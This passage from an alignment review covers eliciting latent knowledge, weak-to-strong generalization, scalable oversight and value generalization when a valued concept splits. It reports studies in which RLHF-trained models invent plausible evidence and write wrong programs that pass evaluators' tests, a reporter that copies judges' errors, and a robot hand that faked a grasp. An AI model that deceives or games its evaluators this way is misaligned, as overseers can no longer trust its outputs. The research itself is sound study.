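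Shared representations don't determine whether the reporter learns the right value either. A predictor trained on scenes with people in them will probably learn how people form beliefs, and a reporter can reuse that knowledge as easily as the predictor's knowledge of the diamond. Christiano and colleagues warn that letting the reporter share parameters with the predictor might make it more likely to imitate humans. If values and the world model use the same features, then both the right value and the wrong one are easy to learn.

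### Errors that a pattern can explain

The argument so far assumes that the judges make no mistakes on the training cases. If they do make mistakes, the human simulator can copy them and earn more reward than an honest reporter, rather than the same amount, so training favors the simulator.

A critic of Turner's diamond proposal considered this a fatal flaw. The critic argued that if trainers sometimes reward the wrong object, the agent will learn the process that produces the labels, because that concept fits the mislabelled cases and "diamond" doesn't. Turner replied that his story didn't need perfect labels. He imagined giving the agent between 50 and 1,000 labels when it already had a concept of diamonds but had never encountered the labelling process. If a trainer accidentally rewarded the agent near a wall, the update might slightly strengthen a habit of turning at walls, but the diamond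 shard would survive. He expected the strength of the intended value to depend fairly smoothly on the quality of the labels.

The critic answered that the agent can learn to exploit a simple pattern in the labellers' mistakes without understanding the labellers. The critic's example was a robot hand that people trained by rating its attempts to grasp a ball. It learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to grasp it.

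Some arithmetic shows why the pattern matters. Suppose a reporter's loss on each case is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the judges' label. If 1 percent of the labels are wrong at random, no reporter can foresee which ones. The best that either can do is to give its answer a probability of 99 percent, for an average loss of

$$-0.99 \ln 0.99 - 0.01 \ln 0.01 \approx 0.056.$$

The two reporters are still tied. If the judges make just as many mistakes, but always on convincing fakes, the direct translator's best loss is still 0.056, while the human simulator can predict every mistake and get its loss close to zero.

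Turner's reply is therefore convincing for accidental mistakes, but a low error rate doesn't protect the agent if the errors follow a pattern. Noisy and biased ratings also differed in this way in the small conservation network.

A predictable error might also merely accompany the intended value, as Turner suggested to Soares about proxies. Another participant expected many shards, each based on a slightly different idea of a diamond, but the critic thought the shards that best fitted the labels would quickly gain influence over the rest. Neither had an experiment to settle the disagreement.

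The more examples the training needs, the more accurate their labels must be. Christiano and colleagues calculate that if 10,000 examples are enough to produce the honest reporter, designers can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. If training takes a billion examples, they might need fewer than one error in a billion. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing only answers people are confident are wrong, and training an AI critic to point out what people may have overlooked. They were more hopeful about these remedies than about breaking the tie when the labels are perfect.

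### Training models on human approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at its task or only better at convincing people.

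In the first task, Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on ratings of arguments about such questions and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a small coding model wrote programs. During training, it was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated how students check programs. Ten students then had ten minutes to check each program.

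The table compares the models before and after RLHF. Any wrong verdict counts as an evaluator error, and the last column covers only outputs that were wrong.

| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors (%) | Wrong outputs approved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| General preferences | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

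The models hardly became more accurate in any of the three cases. After training on ratings of arguments, the evaluators did worse than chance.

The trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The coding model's programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, even though the model never saw those tests in training. The student evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they weren't being lazy.

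For comparison, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct. Accuracy improved, and wrong outputs misled people far less often. This matters for the gradualist because it shows that much of the harm came from flaws in the reward, as the biased-target calculation would predict, and not from reinforcement learning in general.

The evaluators mainly lacked time, because people with no time limit had supplied the correct answers. Nobody needed an unfamiliar concept to see that an answer was wrong. The experiment used small models and didn't test how the effect changes with the evaluators' skill. But it shows that optimizing for approval can make judges less accurate, so a judge who was good enough at the start may not remain so, even if the system's concepts stay the same.

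It would help if designers could read the truth from the model's activations. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, fine-tuned models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to a model's activations, could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one. Wen and colleagues tried a similar kind of detector, which had worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own coding model. Possibly the small coding model's activations often contained no information that its programs were wrong.

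### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human judge with a weaker AI model. They trained a small model on correct answers, let it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on these imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. If the weak teacher's accuracy is $w$, the strong student's is $s$ and that of the student with correct labels is $c$, the share of the gap that the student recovers is

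$$\frac{s-w}{c-w}.$$

In one experiment with images, the teacher was right 56.6 percent of the time. The student was right 64.2 percent of the time when trained on the teacher's labels and 74.9 percent when trained on correct labels. With the teacher's labels, it recovered about 42 percent of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels.

The main experiments used OpenAI's language models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 sets of language questions, the students recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers. On the third task, predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people preferred, students usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent. This task is the closest of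 the three to learning values, and it had the worst results. The labels it treated as correct were also human preferences, which may contain errors.

The researchers improved some of these results by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, including those that contradict the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. The added term helped less, or made results worse, when the student was only slightly stronger than the teacher.

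Burns and colleagues also tested how the pattern of errors affects the student. In one experiment, the teacher used a subset of the student's own features, so the student could copy its errors exactly, and the student ended up hardly better than the teacher. When the researchers replaced these errors with an equal number of random ones, the student did much better than its labels. Only the pattern of errors differed, which supports the critic's side of the argument about Turner's labels.

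With ordinary weak teachers, larger students copied fewer of their errors than smaller students did, which is encouraging. But the teachers were language models, and a student may have few features for predicting another model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues expect future systems to be much better at imitating people because they will have learned from so much human text. They also note that their students had read many good human answers before the experiment, so the weak labels only had to bring out knowledge that people already had. Knowledge that people lack might be harder to elicit from a superhuman system.

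### Scalable oversight in 2025 and 2026

Scalable oversight is the search for ways for a weaker system to reliably supervise a stronger one (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). One is debate, in which two strong models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes several experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many of the judges' mistakes came from the consultant obscuring relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate has a reason to expose.

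*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is closer to the gradualist's problem because it studies the labels that would serve as reward. It compares labels from weaker judges who have heard a debate, heard a consultant or seen only an answer, and finds that debate helps. Debate can therefore make correction more accurate. But a debater has to expose a false video in terms the judge can follow. If the argument relies on physics the judge doesn't know, the other debater can dispute the physics too.

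The size of the gap also matters. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled oversight as a game between players of unequal ability, using Elo ratings as in chess. If the overseer's rating exceeds the other player's by $\Delta$ points, its chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}.$$

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* fitted such ratings to four games, including debate and a contest to find a backdoor in computer code. At the same rating gap between supervisor and system, supervision succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in all four games as the supervised system grew stronger.

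Engels also analysed nested oversight, in which a trusted system supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. In an example with invented numbers, the final system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer, but the rules of the game give every overseer an advantage worth 400 points. Direct oversight then succeeds 9 percent of the time. With two steps of 400 points, each succeeds half the time, so both succeed 25 percent of the time if the steps are independent. Four equal steps raise the overall success rate to 33 percent, but eight lower it to 27 percent, because each extra step is another chance to fail.

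Other methods divide the judging into parts that people can manage. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with questions beyond any one expert, using labels that rule out a wrong answer without giving the right one. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If experts rule out the system's answer on 10 percent of questions, the system is wrong on about 30 percent. Nobody has to know the right answers, but each expert has to be right about their own field. Somebody also has to list the options, and these would leave out any distinction that no field has drawn.

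*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes that a person accept a model's claim only after it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is one in ten and the checks are independent, a false claim has a one in a thousand chance of passing three. Relying on checks reduces the influence of persuasive argument, which was the problem in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. But the checks still have to test for the right thing. Three accurate tests for birdsong can't establish that a bird is present, because a loudspeaker playing a recording would pass them all.

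*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports progress on these methods in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production. It also reports no known research on how people could oversee the large volumes of code and experiments that automated AI research produces.

### Getting the values right before the judges fall behind

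Gradualists can answer that judges don't have to keep up with the system forever. In Turner's story, the diamond shard forms while trainers can still recognize every object they show the robot. If training attaches a value to the right concept during that period, the system may go on applying it correctly to cases no person could judge, making much of the later feedback unnecessary.

The results on language questions give this some support. Students outperformed their teachers, and in another test by Burns and colleagues, large models often did well after training only on easy questions with correct labels. Results looked even better in preliminary tests where GPT-4 rated the questions' difficulty, though noisy ratings may have made the split between easy and hard questions less clear. The control experiment by Wen and colleagues is also consistent with this, because models that learned from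 correct rewards misled people less even when the models' answers were wrong.

Results in chess are less hopeful. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to puzzles that people find easy. The models got better at these puzzles and at somewhat harder ones, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, or slightly worse. Bad judging can't explain this, because all the labels were correct. Chess skill isn't a value, and a model may fail to find the best move while still favouring a win. But the result is a reason not to assume that good feedback on easy cases will carry over to difficult ones.

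Values that generalize well at first may also deteriorate if the judges keep giving feedback after they fall behind. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then began to fall during its first pass through the labels, as it learned the teacher's errors. On language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but identifying that moment required the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and advises against training a strong model too long on weak labels.

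Stopping the feedback can also lead to errors, because nothing then corrects the values if the concepts keep changing. Suppose the lag in the small network has settled at 4 degrees when the judges' target moves 20 degrees away from live birds, on the side where the head trails. The feature still turns by 1 degree per step. For the first 19 steps, ending all feedback leaves a smaller error than continuing it, but after that it leaves a larger one. To decide whether to stop, designers would have to know both how wrong the judges were and how fast the system's concepts were changing.

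None of these experiments tested that second rate. The student models in Burns and colleagues' work had learned their concepts before they saw any weak labels, so fine-tuning mostly had to connect those concepts to a task. The results are therefore better evidence that good feedback can select the right existing concept than that a value will stay attached to that concept through years of further learning.

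## A valued concept that splits or is replaced

A value can stay attached to its concept and still change, because the concept may come to cover different things. Until learning splits or replaces the concept, nobody can tell whether a system's value follows the concept or keeps the intended meaning.

### Diamond after nuclear physics

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, starts with a goal that seems to need no interpretation. An AI should make as much diamond as possible, and a carbon atom counts as diamond if it has covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. In the AI's world model, an atom is a basic object with a type number, and carbon is type 6. The utility function counts every type-6 object whose list of neighbours contains exactly four other type-6 objects.

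Then experiments reveal that atoms have nuclei. If the AI can consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms, it has to explain the results with one of those. The simplest such world contains an enormous computer, built of atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and controls what the AI's camera shows. The AI would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside this imaginary computer. This is an extreme case of what a LessWrong reader predicted in 2011 for agents that can't leave their built-in ontology.

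An AI that can adopt nuclear physics has a more sensible option, which Arbital calls utility rebinding. It can decide that its carbon atoms were always atoms with six protons, and keep counting them. But most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, while those of carbon-14 have eight. The AI's old Type 6 covered both, because they form the same chemical bonds. Now that the AI can tell them apart, it has to decide whether a crystal of carbon-14 is diamond. It would be heavier and radioactive, and half its atoms would turn into nitrogen within about 5,700 years. A chemist might still count it as diamond, but somebody who wanted diamonds to last might not.

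The original definition doesn't mention neutrons, so it can't settle the question. Arbital compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees. Once people describe minds by their parts and abilities, such as the size of the frontal cortex, empathy and recursive language, any definition of "person" in those terms implies an answer about chimpanzees. Rebinding a value therefore involves a value judgment as well as a translation.

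A concept that an AI values can split or be replaced even if the AI discovers no new physics. A realistic AI would model the world at several levels, thinking about wings when designing an aeroplane and atoms when doing chemistry. According to Arbital, it would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered what lies beneath quarks.

One commenter objected that the problem is an artefact of the toy example, since hardly anyone thinks designers should write goals directly in a fixed ontology. The process that first taught the AI what a "programmer" is could teach it again under the new physics, or the AI's beliefs about what the word refers to might adjust along with its other beliefs. This is close to the gradualist reply, and it works well for ordinary diamonds. The objection doesn't help with carbon-14 if the AI's training on diamonds never distinguished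 carbon-14 from ordinary carbon.

### Two successors that agree on the past

Suppose the conservation system has received a reward of 1 for each pigeon of a rare species it protected, and has a single concept for the species. As it learns genetics, that concept splits into two. The first is descent, with $a = 1$ if a bird descends from the rare species and 0 otherwise. The second is form, with $b = 1$ if a bird looks and behaves like the rare species and 0 otherwise. Every bird the system has encountered had both properties or neither. Geneticists then edit common pigeons until they look and behave like the rare ones. These edited birds have $a = 0$ and $b = 1$.

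The system could now value a bird at

$$V = (1-p)\,a + p\,b,$$

where $p$ is the share of the value that depends on form. A rare pigeon scores 1 and an ordinary one scores 0 whatever $p$ is, so every value of $p$ fits the past rewards perfectly. An edited pigeon scores $p$, which the past rewards leave open. This is an instance of what de Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the value generalization problem, in which an AI has to predict the rest of our values from a limited sample.

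Training still produces some value of $p$, determined by the network's inductive bias, meaning the tendencies in its design and training that favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Suppose a linear value head starts with both weights at zero and learns from the old cases by gradient descent. If the two features are equally strong, their weights grow together and $p$ ends at 0.5. If the network learned mostly from photographs, the feature for form might be three times as strong. Its weight then receives three times the gradient, and each unit of weight has three times the effect, so form contributes nine times as much to the score and $p$ ends at 0.9. If the network learned mostly from pedigrees, $p$ could be 0.1, even though the rewards are the same in all three cases.

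The difference matters when the system has to choose between plan A, which protects 40 rare pigeons, and plan B, which releases 60 edited ones. Plan A scores 40 for every $p$, while plan B scores $60p$. The system therefore prefers A at $p = 0.5$ (40 to 30) and B at $p = 0.9$ (54 to 40).

Suppose that $p$ moves from 0.5 to 0.9 in a hundred steps of 0.004. A small amount of weight decay could cause this, because the stronger feature can produce the same score with smaller weights. Throughout the move, rare pigeons score almost exactly 1 and common ones 0. The updates are tiny, the training error stays near zero and performance on familiar cases never drops. All of this would be equally true if the designers had wanted $p = 0.1$. A smooth transition is therefore no evidence that the system has arrived at the right successor, though a gradualist would take it as a sign that co-adaptation was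 going well.

The account of the settled lag in the small network relied on there being one right direction for the value head to follow, but here the past does not determine one. A single reliable rating of an edited pigeon would determine $p$, if the judges could recognize such a bird and knew what they thought of it.

### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong calls this kind of event model splintering. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he defines it as what happens when the features or concepts behind a goal or reward function break down. One of his examples is the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. He calls the remedy concept extrapolation, which means extending the old concept sensibly into the new model.

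Armstrong describes a model by its features, the environments where it applies and the probabilities it gives to some features in the light of others. A refined model covers the old environments and is better in some way, such as accuracy. A map $q$ turns the refined description of an old environment, $e^*$, back into the old description. A new reward function $R^*$ is then a refactoring of the old one, $R$, if

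$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*))$$

for every old environment. In the pigeon example, each value of $p$ gives a different refactoring. The reward splinters if several natural refactorings disagree about environments that the refined model allows.

A concept can gain detail without splintering. Armstrong imagines a sorter that counts red cubes among blue eggs. If it learns to tell red from reddish purple, and every cube is one or the other, the natural refactorings still agree. But if only eggs had been furry before, a single furry red cube is enough to make the refactorings disagree.

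The weak point is the word "natural". A reward for every red object except one particular cube that the sorter hasn't seen yet also fits its past experience. Armstrong excludes such rewards by requiring simplicity, but what counts as simple depends on the features an agent starts with. A measure of simplicity is an inductive bias, so the formalism makes the choice of measure explicit without showing which one is right.

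It does show that a chain of natural steps can end at a reward that was not the only natural reading of the training, which bears directly on the gradualist reply. Suppose the conservation system at first describes birds only by their form. When it meets edited pigeons, it naturally extends the reward to them. When it later learns about pedigrees, it naturally continues to reward form. Neither step involves a choice. But if the system compared its final model directly with its training cases, in which form and descent always occurred together, it would find that those cases don't settle which of the two to reward. Armstrong therefore wants an AI to look for splintering by comparing its present model with a model of the training environment, and not just with its previous version. Ordinary gradient training makes no such comparison.

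Armstrong suggests that an AI should become more cautious or ask for feedback when it detects splintering. A reader pointed out that a system can also fail without refining its model, as a classifier does if it has learned to tell cats from dogs by colour. The reader also doubted that any measure of uncertainty would catch every dangerous case. Armstrong replied that detection is a matter of degree. In the pigeon example, the system must notice that edited birds differ from its training cases in a way that matters, which it would fail to do if it represented only form.

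### What a value refers to

Telling the system to keep the old meaning may not avoid these problems, because it is hard to say what that instruction asks for. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, explains why in *The Pointers Problem*. People mostly value latent variables, which are things their world model infers to explain what they observe, such as trees or the happiness of strangers. They also want the things themselves to go well, not just their own estimates. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to be happy and would not be satisfied with a false belief that they are, but if there are no ghosts, an AI has nothing to improve.

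The pointers problem is to determine what, if anything, in the world or in another agent's model corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model, and to define that correspondence. An AI that adopts the person's model also adopts its mistakes, but a better model may not contain the person's variables. Wentworth considered the pointers problem the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

This also makes "the intended meaning" less definite than it sounds. The conservationists who asked the system to protect rare pigeons may never have considered descent and form separately. If so, their intentions don't settle whether edited pigeons count. Abram Demski, whose name for the problem Wentworth adopted, added that the answer should depend on the preferences of the agent who holds the values, and that a general method for matching models could not supply it. Someone who stops believing in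 ghosts might start caring about the memory of the dead, or might not replace that concern with another. De Blanc's map would instead transfer the value to whatever in the new model behaves most like a ghost, which could be a draught.

### Translating a value or changing it

A concept may also change because an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls this value systematization. A person with separate rules against lying and killing might come to see both as ways to prevent harm, and then judge new cases by harm alone. Ngo expects this to happen to the extent that agents value simplicity, or have an incomplete ontology and want well-defined preferences over a wide range of situations.

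A critic replied that Ngo was combining processes that should be kept separate. An agent can translate a value to another level of its world model without changing its ontology. An agent with a perfect world model that cares about two people may work to improve the whole economy, but only as a means of helping them. The critic argued that if an agent's model of what it values is accurate at its own level, and no other value conflicts, learning about other levels gives it no reason to change the value. For example, learning about a friend's cells needn't change one's love for the friend.

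The two then discussed an agent that wants one particular gear in a machine to keep turning. The critic thought that learning what the rest of the machine does would not change what the agent wants. Ngo answered that a self-repairing gear might exchange its atoms until it could not be clearly distinguished from another gear. "The gear that moves the piston" would then be a simpler thing to value, and the agent might switch to that without having made any mistake. The critic saw this as an agent finding out what it had valued all along. The critic also argued that having no values at all would be simplest, and so doubted that a preference for simplicity is usually strong enough to override other values.

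The critic's distinction helps in interpreting the evidence for the gradualist reply. A delivery robot that learns a bridge is closed and picks a new route is pursuing the same goal with a better model of the world. Its success is little evidence of what would happen if the concept of delivery split in two. Ngo's gear is closer to the pigeons, because both readings fit everything the agent wanted before. Calling the result a discovery assumes that one reading was already correct, but a network with a single feature for both may contain nothing that makes either one correct.

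### The paper moon

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Steven Byrnes proposes to give an AI a value by editing its value function. The AI first learns the concept of human flourishing from human language. Its developers then find the activations that go with the concept and set their value very high. Byrnes compares the result to a person who hears their hero call the moon wonderful and from then on likes everything connected with it. He calls this the least bad plan he knows, and says he doesn't know whether it would lead to a good future.

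He considers whether such an AI might make itself falsely believe that people are flourishing, and he thinks it would not. Someone who loves the moon would not change their own mind to believe that the moon is a paper circle taped to the ceiling. They would judge that plan by their present values, while still knowing that the paper isn't the moon. Turner gave a similar answer about friends and daydreams.

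This is a good argument about changes that an agent plans, but much of what an agent learns changes its concepts without any planning, so it has no chance to reject the change based on its values. If prediction training slowly makes the moon feature respond to paper circles as well, the agent may never get to decide whether to accept this. Byrnes acknowledges this gap. He expects the associations behind "human flourishing" to diverge as the AI learns more, after which the AI will somehow decide what it cares about, and "we have no control over how that process will unfold".

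A commenter objected that people mistake paper for the moon all the time. Someone who values peace in their family may avoid every argument and leave the conflicts unresolved. If a friend points this out, they judge the advice by a concept that already counts avoidance as peace, so the advice looks like a threat to peace. The mechanism that protects a good concept from corruption can also keep a poor one from improving. Byrnes answered that the objection mixes separate failures. An AI might have a value attached to the wrong concept from the start, or it might have the right long-term preferences and act against them through ignorance. He added that he would want an AI with good desires to resist changing them, and one with bad desires to accept change. When a concept has just split, the AI's designers may not yet know whether its desires are good or bad.

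### Old concepts as coarse descriptions

The best defence of the gradualist reply is that learning rarely destroys a useful concept. A better theory has to account for what the old one predicted correctly, so the concepts behind those predictions usually survive as coarse descriptions. For example, chemists still use the concept of carbon, and nuclear physics explains why it works.

The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* imagines scientists studying the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. They see only the reports of two sensors, A and B, each of which might fire on 0.1 percent of time steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 percent of steps, but the scientists see this on 0.01 percent, a hundred times as often. They suppose that an object travels between the sensors and call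 it a glider, without knowing that it is a pattern of five live cells. If they later discover the cells, they will understand gliders more deeply but have no reason to stop talking about them, and someone who valued gliders could go on valuing them.

A concept can survive in this way without settling whether it covers every new case. If a different pattern also set off B 100 steps after A, the scientists would have to decide whether it was a glider, and they could not settle this from their old records. But such cases might be rare, and an AI that mostly produced typical gliders would do mostly what its designers wanted. Turner had the same hope for diamonds. This is less reassuring if the unusual cases are easier to produce, as edited pigeons might be.

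Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many kinds of learner will arrive at much the same high-level concepts, because the structure of the world makes those concepts useful. In an early form of the idea, from *The Pointers Problem*, even an alien with a very different world model could recognize the pattern people call a tree, because you can learn about other trees by examining one.

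Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed this research programme in *Natural Abstractions* (2023) and found that its theorems did not yet support several of its main claims, and that there had been little progress on experiments. Wentworth and David Lorell have since proved a more relevant result in *Natural Latents* (2025). Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observations, such as a tree's leaf and its bark, and let $\Lambda$ be a latent variable, such as its species. The variable is natural if

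$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda),$$

and if either observation alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$. In other words, the species accounts for everything the leaf and bark have in common, and an expert can read it off either one. Now suppose that two agents make the same predictions about the observations, and that each agent's latent variables account for what the observations have in common. If one agent's variable is natural, it is a function of the other agent's variables, so a translation exists. The result also holds approximately when the conditions do.

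This is about the best theoretical support the gradualist can get, since it identifies concepts that are safe to carry from one ontology to another. But it does not cover the rare pigeon. Before the edited birds arrived, either a pedigree or a photograph was enough to identify the species. Afterwards, a photograph no longer reveals descent, so the second condition fails for the distinction that needs a decision. The theorem also assumes that the agents already make the same predictions, but an agent that has learned something important makes different predictions than it did before.

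There is some evidence that trained networks converge. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. They took captioned pictures and checked whether the pictures that a vision model places close together have captions that a language model also places close together. The overlap was larger for better language models, but the highest score was about 0.16, where 1 would mean complete overlap. They left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

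Jha, Zhang and colleagues had a more striking result in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). They learned to translate one model's representations of texts into another's without using matching pairs, much as de Blanc matched his corridors by structure alone. The similarity between a translation and the true representation reached 0.92, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

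*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) is more sceptical. It found that common measures of similarity can rise simply because the networks are larger. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent similarity in the overall arrangement of representations, but different models still tended to place the same items near each other.

Agreement about neighbours helps much less with dividing a concept than with finding one. Nearly any good model will place an edited pigeon close to a rare one, which leaves $p$ undetermined. These studies also compare different models, mostly on the kind of material people produce, and do not follow one model's concepts as its picture of the world changes. If very capable systems do converge, it might be on concepts that people lack. The results also concern representation, so they do not show whether a value would move to the better concept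 or stay with the old one, as with Turner's gradient starvation.

### When people prefer the revised concept

Some splits have an obvious answer. The people who asked the conservation system for birds did not mean loudspeakers. But a system should not always stick to its designers' first concept, because people sometimes learn something and decide that the concept was too narrow. Armstrong thinks much moral reasoning works like this. People begin with firm intuitions about loosely defined features, and when they find that those features don't always occur together, they work out what to do with the intuitions. Someone who once cared about honour may come to see it as several separate ideas and want to keep only some of them.

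Byrnes's plan has the same difficulty. An AI that valued human flourishing might stop people from changing themselves into something superficially different, because the result would no longer match its concept of a human. The AI would then be keeping a meaning of "human" that those people had given up.

Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are not defined for the new case. Asking people more questions helps with the first kind. For the second, he proposes in *Reward Splintering for AI Design* that people rely on their preferences about how to extend values, such as preferences for consistency, simplicity, respect for the individual and analogy with other values. If these still allow several answers, he would accept a conservative mix of them.

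A cautious system can judge each plan by its worst score. Releasing 60 edited pigeons scores 0 if only descent counts and 60 if only form counts. Protecting 40 rare ones scores 40 either way, so the system protects them. This is sensible while people are undecided. But if they would have accepted edited birds, the system has passed up the higher-scoring plan, and the loss grows if it never asks again.

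Designers would therefore want a system to accept only the revisions that people endorse, which requires a test of endorsement. People's approval after hearing the system's explanation isn't enough, since models trained for approval have learned to make wrong answers convincing. It would help if people considered the new cases before the system had a stake in the answer, and if the system delayed irreversible steps until they had done so. Both measures require the system to recognize that a concept has split, though they don't require a theory of concepts.

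Armstrong wants an AI to check with people at first when it extends values, and eventually to continue by itself when they can no longer guide it. The AI would have learned its way of extending values, which could therefore splinter like any other concept. According to Arbital, asking for help has a similar weakness. An AI that had learned to consult its programmers, and had defined them as objects made of fundamental carbon atoms, might find nothing in its new model of physics that fit the definition.
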